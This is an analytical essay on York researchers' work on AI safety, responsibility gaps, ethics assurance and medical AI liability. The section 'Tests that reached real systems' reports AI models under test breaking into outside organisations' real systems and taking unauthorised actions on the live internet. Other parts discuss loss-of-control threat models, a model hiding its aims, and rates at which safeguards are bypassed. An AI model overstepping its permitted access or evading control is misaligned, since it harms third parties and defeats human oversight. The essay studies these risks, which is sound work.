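In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli compare "upstream" safety work, on a general-purpose model, with "downstream" safety work, on a particular system in use.

In downstream work, the older kind, engineers start from a hazard in a known setting and look for its causes. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, maintenance staff may be most at risk, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

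Upstream work examines what a model could do, whoever uses it, such as help to make a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or evade human control. Developers test the model, try to make it misbehave and retrain it. McDermid and colleagues find these tests useful but lacking in context. A safety-critical system might have a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They say that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what people use the model for.

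They think upstream researchers could borrow the practice of designing a whole system so that no single fault causes a disaster. Engineers also look for "common mode" failures, in which two parts fail in the same way at the same time. In one proposal for advanced AI, a trusted AI adviser vouches for another model. Suppose the adviser and a separate filter each miss one dangerous output in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same dangerous output one time in ten thousand. But the second check adds nothing if they learned from the same data and miss exactly the same outputs, because one dangerous output in a hundred still gets past both.

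Downstream engineers could use what upstream researchers know about how models go wrong. One example is distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those in the training data. This concept is too general for a hazard analysis, so the team suggests turning it into questions about a particular use. For a car trained in France and driven in Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. The team calls this idea speculative and expects to need software for much of the analysis, because doing it by hand would be far too slow.

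McDermid and colleagues conclude that upstream safety is a tributary of downstream safety but also "a river in its own right". They would split regulation in a similar way. A maritime regulator, for example, would examine AI that plans voyages. A national AI regulator would advise the maritime regulator and handle direct uses of general models, as well as failures that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport going down together.

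This arrangement suits a risk that arises in a known application better than it suits a model that can evade control. McDermid and colleagues write that a model able to gather resources and run more copies of itself might do something dangerous or might just produce pictures of cats, and that one can only tell which from the context. But people who worry about loss of control expect that a capable enough model could leave the setting its operators chose for it.

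Habli's published advice has changed on one practical point. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues saw "considerable merit" in a proposal for a red team to present regulators with a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. A year later Feakins and colleagues, again including Habli, criticised the proposal, pointing out that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases.

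### "The existential risk narrative"

In his 2025 paper, Habli complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" and of people who deliberately play down real safety concerns. He made the same complaints in the 2024 version. In a staff interview for the University of York, he said he hoped that billionaires and politicians "may eventually get bored of the existential risk narrative", which would let people concentrate on the benefits of AI and on reducing its harms. Ana MacIntosh, the centre's director of operations, told the university that AI systems and robots are tools and that she was not concerned "they'll run away by themselves". She said people are responsible for them and can make good or bad decisions.

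In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing for international safeguards on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), policy frameworks in the EU, California and China now include loss of control. The paper uses the term for AI systems that operate outside effective control when regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

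Some of the people who warn that AI could escape human control or kill everyone work at AI companies. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that without better alignment "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He considers the risk from present models low but worries about systems that AI helps to build.

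Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, not a measured rate, but Christiano's word "permanently" raises a real difficulty for York's approach. Safety engineers learn from failures, and a dynamic safety case relies on operators being able to switch a system off while they revise the safety argument. If the first serious failure takes away that ability, they get no chance to revise the argument.

Habli's view of this has changed somewhat. His 2025 paper adds a warning, absent in 2024, that uncontrolled use of general-purpose models "could have large-scale and catastrophic consequences". In 2026 he and his co-authors gave an example of a safety case in which one of the two hazards is a model that hides its true aims. He now treats at least part of the threat as an engineering problem, though he may still think politicians talk about extinction too much.

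McDermid was one of 24 senior advisers who reviewed drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The others included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts. The report states that it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, so McDermid's role is not evidence that he expects loss of control. The 2026 edition narrowed its subject to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. Habli and McDermid's comprehensive scope can include both.

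### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models' task was to find information hidden on another machine. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was set up wrongly and did have access. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. An OpenAI test agent had also broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

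In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar calls the OpenAI case more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. This fits MacIntosh's view, since people built the tests and made the mistakes. Anthropic partly agreed. TechSpot quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" but also admitting that its models are not "perfectly aligned". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the incidents independently.

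Poor containment explains less about the case at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Habli's framework can classify these events by whether anyone intended the harm. Unintended harm is an accident or incident, and malicious harm is a security event. Nobody running the tests wanted to hurt the organisations, so these were accidents. Bengio and colleagues similarly list loss of control under "malfunctions", separately from malicious use.

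The usual methods for preventing accidents fit less well, because many are designed to find a part that breaks, and here the models were doing what the test required, but in the wrong place. McDermid and colleagues have a concept for this, "safety of the intended function", which car engineers use to ask whether a system is safe even if everything works as designed.

Persistence is harder to deal with. A worn valve does not look for a way round the alarm, but a capable model may try one route after another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, an update that McDermid also advised on, found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success on each, $p$, would follow from

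$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5$$

which gives about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts therefore fails half the time against ten. Those attackers were people, but the arithmetic is the same for a model that keeps trying.

Security engineers already plan for a determined opponent by drawing attack trees, which set out the possible routes to a goal. Habli and McDermid argued in 2024 that safety and security teams should work together, but their examples of deliberate harm involved human attackers, such as someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car. The 2026 incidents show that engineers also need these methods when nobody is malicious.

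Safety engineering has other tools that could help. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method that treats safety as a matter of keeping control. Analysts ask what happens if a control action is missing, causes a hazard or lasts for the wrong length of time. In Anthropic's tests, the missing action was cutting off the internet, and few other barriers remained because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

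York's insistence on context is useful here because a system can also do harm during a test. Habli and McDermid's own example of an AI accident involved a test vehicle, the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified Herzberg, and the investigators gave the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. In a hazard analysis of Anthropic's tests, analysts could have asked what would happen if the simulation were connected to the internet. For the institute's test, where internet access was part of the plan, they would have had to ask what else could keep the model away from other people's systems.

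## What the investigators bring from engineering, philosophy, law and the social sciences

Engineers can keep a test system off the internet, but their training does not tell them who deserves blame if someone forgets to, or who should compensate the people harmed. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) addressed these questions in *Mind the Gaps* as a team from different fields. Simon Burton was then at the engineering company Bosch, and Tom Lawton worked at a hospital in Bradford. The other four were at York: Habli, McDermid, the lawyer Phillip Morgan and the philosopher Zoe Porter.

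The investigators describe three gaps. The semantic gap is the difference between what designers want a system to do and what they manage to specify. In a responsibility gap, the system contributes to harm but nobody has enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. In a liability gap, the injured person has nobody to claim compensation from. All three arise because the surroundings are unpredictable, the system is complicated, and people hand over decisions to it.

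### One patient, three gaps

One of the team's examples is the AI Clinician, which advises intensive-care doctors on treating sepsis with fluids and vasopressors. It uses 48 variables from the patient's electronic record to place the patient in one of 750 states. It then recommends one of five dose levels, including zero, for each treatment, regardless of how the patient reached that state.

Electronic records do not capture every change in the fluid in a patient's body, so the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can tell that the patient is already "waterlogged". The semantic gap here is the difference between the system the designers wanted, which gives fluid to patients who need it, and the one they could specify, which moves patients towards states with better scores, as judged from the recorded numbers.

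Suppose the doctor follows the advice and the patient's lungs fill with fluid. Burton and colleagues use two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. A person must have controlled the action, so that it reflected what they intended, and must have understood it and its likely consequences. The designers did not intend this result and could not foresee every combination of symptoms. The doctor made the final decision, but could not see how the system reached its advice and may have been too busy to question it. The responsibility gap is narrower than with a driverless car, because a person still decides.

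The patient now wants compensation. If a doctor negligently gives too much fluid, the patient can sue both the doctor and the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent. If the doctor reasonably relied on the software, the doctor was not negligent either, so the hospital is not vicariously liable.

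The patient could claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and would have to prove a defect but not negligence. However, the Act probably does not cover software supplied without hardware. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time.

The semantic gap makes such claims harder, but the liability gap arises because hospitals and companies are replacing employees, who can commit civil wrongs, with systems that cannot. A hospital would escape vicarious liability even if its software had a perfect specification.

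To address the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues suggest "reflective equilibrium", a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise either until the two fit. A design team might decide, for example, that the AI Clinician should never recommend fluid for a patient whom nobody has examined. The designers would then have more control over such cases and could answer for them. But the method helps least with cases the team doesn't think of, which are the most likely to leave a gap.

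To close the liability gap, they propose a law that treats the system as if it were a person, solely to make its user liable. Their aim is "tech neutrality", meaning that a hospital should not be able to reduce its compensation bill by replacing a doctor with an equally risky machine. Parliament had already dealt with driverless cars in 2018 by making the vehicle's insurer liable.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

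Habli later led a project on responsibility for autonomous systems. The University of York's *Project team* lists McDermid, Morgan and Porter, along with the philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Paul Noordhof and the safety engineer Philippa Ryan. The partners included the Bradford hospitals and Wayve, a self-driving company.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The table applies these four meanings to the waterlogged patient.

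| Sense | What it requires | Can an AI system qualify? | The waterlogged patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring about the outcome | Yes | The system, its designers and the doctor |
| Role | Having a task or a duty | Tasks only | The doctor must examine the patient; the hospital must train its staff |
| Legal liability (negligence) | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty covers | No | Anyone who failed in such a duty |
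| Moral | Causing the outcome voluntarily, when one could reasonably have foreseen it; blame also requires falling short of a moral standard | No | Anyone who could have foreseen the harm and acted otherwise |

Keeping the senses apart makes it harder to blame whoever was closest to the accident. After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but they would also ask whether Uber had built in enough protection and employed engineers who knew about safety.

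Their full worked example is an imaginary collision at sea. It shows how to work out who did what, but not whether real investigators would reach fairer conclusions this way.

The paper's current version, which cites work from 2025, lists Habli, McDermid and Porter in York's computer science department and Morgan in its law school. Morgan was still at SAINTS in 2026 and co-wrote that year's critique of frontier safety cases.

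### Do responsibility gaps exist?

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that medical AI creates a responsibility gap. On this view, a gap would exist only if the AI had enough agency to be morally responsible itself at times. Since it doesn't, people can divide responsibility as they do for any complex technology. The designer is responsible for the system's design and performance, the doctor and the hospital for using it, and the doctor for acting on its advice.

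York's researchers agree that AI systems are not moral agents. Porter and colleagues reason that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. The gap that Burton and colleagues describe arises because people lack control and knowledge, which can happen whether or not the machine is an agent.

The denial is stronger if it rests on people's choices. Someone can be responsible for relying on something they don't understand, and Burton and colleagues accept that negligent ignorance is no excuse. If the designers knew that the AI Clinician could not detect when a patient had too much fluid in the body, and released it without a warning, they can be held responsible for the harm even though they never foresaw this patient's case.

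That leaves cases where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was still unexpected. Medicines also cause harm like this, and people usually call it an accident. AI may make such cases more common because its decisions are harder to predict, but neither side measures how common they are.

York's later work moves towards the deniers. Porter and colleagues write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions, unless it can "simply evaporate". This is a good reason to keep looking for someone who could have acted differently, but it doesn't guarantee that such a person exists. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, nobody is morally responsible for it by the team's own conditions, although the law could still make somebody pay.

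### The engineers

McDermid has been professor of software engineering at York since 1987 and is a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to a University of York profile that predates SAINTS, McDermid has advised the Ministry of Defence, NASA and Rolls-Royce, and has been an expert witness in cases about the safety of complex systems. McDermid is also listed there as a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, though that appointment may have ended.

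Colin Paterson studies how the models inside autonomous systems differ from the world in which people use those systems. He told the University of York that, of his published work, he was proudest of *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), which he wrote with Rob Ashmore and Radu Calinescu. It follows a model through data management, learning, verification and deployment, and sets out what developers should be able to demonstrate at each stage. AMLAS later used these as the last four of its six stages.

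An example from Burton and colleagues shows why average accuracy is not enough at the verification stage. A car's model might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give a 26% chance of a pedestrian and 67% of a road sign. Paterson is interested in conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A car that received "pedestrian or road sign" could slow down for either. Paterson called the technique promising but did not claim to have shown that it works.

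Calinescu, a York professor, co-authored both the lifecycle paper and AMLAS but was not a named investigator on the 2023 SAINTS proposal that UKRI published, which lists eleven people. Calinescu may still supervise SAINTS students, since the centre also draws supervisors from outside the proposal team.

Richard Wilson contributes expertise in AI and is not an author of the joint papers on responsibility, ethics and liability. Jo Iacovides co-wrote a proposal for changing how AI presents information to doctors. Ana MacIntosh has a PhD in tissue engineering but no longer does research. She says that York initiatives she has taken part in since 2017 have brought in more than £75 million for work on the safety of autonomous systems.

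### Porter's ethics assurance argument

Porter came to computer science from a philosophy PhD, and before that was chief speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues use the structure of a safety case to argue that a system is ethically acceptable. Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

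1. It is ethically acceptable to use the taxis for this purpose in this city. This means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision. Some may still object, but not with good reason.
2. The benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. This claim about justice directly supports claim 1, and claims 3 to 5 support it in turn.
3. The taxis benefit identified groups. Passengers might get cheaper travel, residents cleaner air and the operator a profit.
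4. The operator has managed the risks of unjustified harm. The ordinary safety case belongs here, together with harms such as invasion of privacy, discrimination and lost jobs.
5. The taxis do not unduly limit people's control over their own lives. One concern is whether a person can stop the system when necessary.
6. People can get enough information about the taxis, and about the decisions behind them, to check the other claims.

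Claims 3, 4 and 5 each produce a table of who gains or loses what, and claim 2 brings the tables together. Suppose the taxis reduce overall road deaths but hit more cyclists than human drivers do. The taxis might pass a safety case based on total casualties. Under claim 2, cyclists could reasonably object that they bear more of the risk and get little in return. The operator might then have to keep the taxis off the main cycle routes.

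Porter and colleagues answer several critics of ethical principles. One critic, Munn, calls such principles meaningless because their terms are vague, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that their argument defines its terms, includes a place to weigh conflicting values, and uses practical engineering work such as checks on training data. They also expect regulators to rely more on ethical frameworks. The reply about vagueness is convincing, but the one about enforcement is a forecast. Until a regulator requires an ethics case, a company can decline to write one.

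Other critics think that hard cases are unique and that people should judge them by comparison with clearer ones. Porter and colleagues see no conflict, since applying a principle also takes judgement, so it matters whose judgement counts. They want the people affected to help complete and check each case, but a company could still choose whom to invite and decide which objections are reasonable.

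Porter and colleagues also leave the question of responsibility to a separate argument, so a taxi company could support all six claims without settling who is responsible for a crash.

The other two philosophers have a smaller part in this work. Thomas Stoneham, a professor of philosophy at York, was on the expert panel that advised the responsibility project. Laura Fearnley's main work with Habli is a paper on how the meaning of "safety" has widened.

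### Morgan and the "liability sink"

Morgan specialises in tort, the law of civil wrongs, particularly vicarious liability. Appeal courts in England, Ireland and Australia have cited his work with approval. He co-edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a doctor could take the legal blame for an AI system's mistake, much as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. In the liability gap, by contrast, the patient goes without compensation. The paper's example is a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, yet NHS guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision.

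If the software's advice is wrong, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. To succeed against the developer, a claimant must find and prove a defect in software that even experts struggle to explain. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital, as the doctor's employer, can afford to pay. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but would first have to show that the developer was liable, and the developer's contract may exclude such requests.

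The two warnings are compatible. If a court thinks it was reasonable to follow the software, the doctor was not negligent and the patient may get no compensation. If the court thinks it was unreasonable, the doctor is liable. In both cases, it is hard to hold the developer liable.

Lawton and colleagues argue that doctors have reason to fear liability even when the hospital pays. They say the hospital pays only because the doctor was at fault, and that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Lawton disclosed a personal interest, describing himself as "a potential liability sink".

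The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) takes up the term and describes how doctors could face a claim for following bad AI advice, but also for rejecting good advice. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that rejecting the advice of a more accurate system is not automatically negligent, and that it depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably, given how well the institution had validated the system and how far the doctor could understand its output. Courts may also draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

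Berz also questions the comparison with employment, because distant companies design and control these systems. Morgan and his co-authors had proposed a new law precisely because software is not an employee. But Berz's point about control still holds, because a hospital can retrain a doctor but usually can't retrain a supplier's model. The hospital would therefore need a practical way to recover its costs from the supplier.

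Lawton and colleagues, including Iacovides, also propose changing the software, though they did not test the new design. Instead of recommending a treatment, the diabetes system could predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each option, for the doctor and patient to discuss. This would bring the doctor's role closer to ordinary practice. However, a prediction can be as wrong as a recommendation, and a busy doctor may trust it just as much.

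There is little evidence so far of how often doctors are held liable for an AI system's mistakes. The Medical Protection Society's two cases are hypothetical, and it expects that the number and type of claims may take years to emerge. It also defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others. But its complaint has support outside medicine. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

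The society wants Britain to follow the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and allow courts to presume a defect in some technically complex cases. Northern Ireland is due to apply those rules from 9 December 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care said in June that it would review the society's recommendations and that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI liability, according to Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors*. The Law Commission published a consultation paper, *Product liability*, on 8 October and is taking responses until 14 January 2027.

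Product liability reform would help patients sue developers. Unlike the change Morgan and his co-authors proposed in 2019, though, it would still let an organisation lower its own liability by replacing employees with machines.

### Chubb and Iglesias

Jennifer Chubb would start before anyone has decided to use AI, whereas engineers, philosophers and lawyers often join a project after that decision. In an interview with the University of York, she said that when people propose AI for a new area, her response is "can we pause and ask if we need to use it at all?"

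Chubb's PhD was on responsibility in science, and in a later fellowship she examined how documentaries use sound to portray AI. She has advised the BBC on the ethics of conversational AI for children's stories. In 2024 she was working with specialists in law and linguistics on what rights people should have over their voices. A cloned voice may not injure anyone, so a traditional hazard analysis could miss the problem, but anyone using Porter's ethics argument would have to consider whether the speaker could reasonably object.

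Cynthia Iglesias approaches the question of need as an economist. She has been at York since 1998 and evaluates medical devices, including software. She has also served on the committee that advises on medical technologies at NICE, which issues guidance on treatments for the NHS in England. Researchers in her field, health technology assessment, weigh what a new device would add to existing care against its cost. A sepsis adviser might be acceptably safe but still a poor purchase if doctors do as well without it or if spending the same money on nurses would save more lives.
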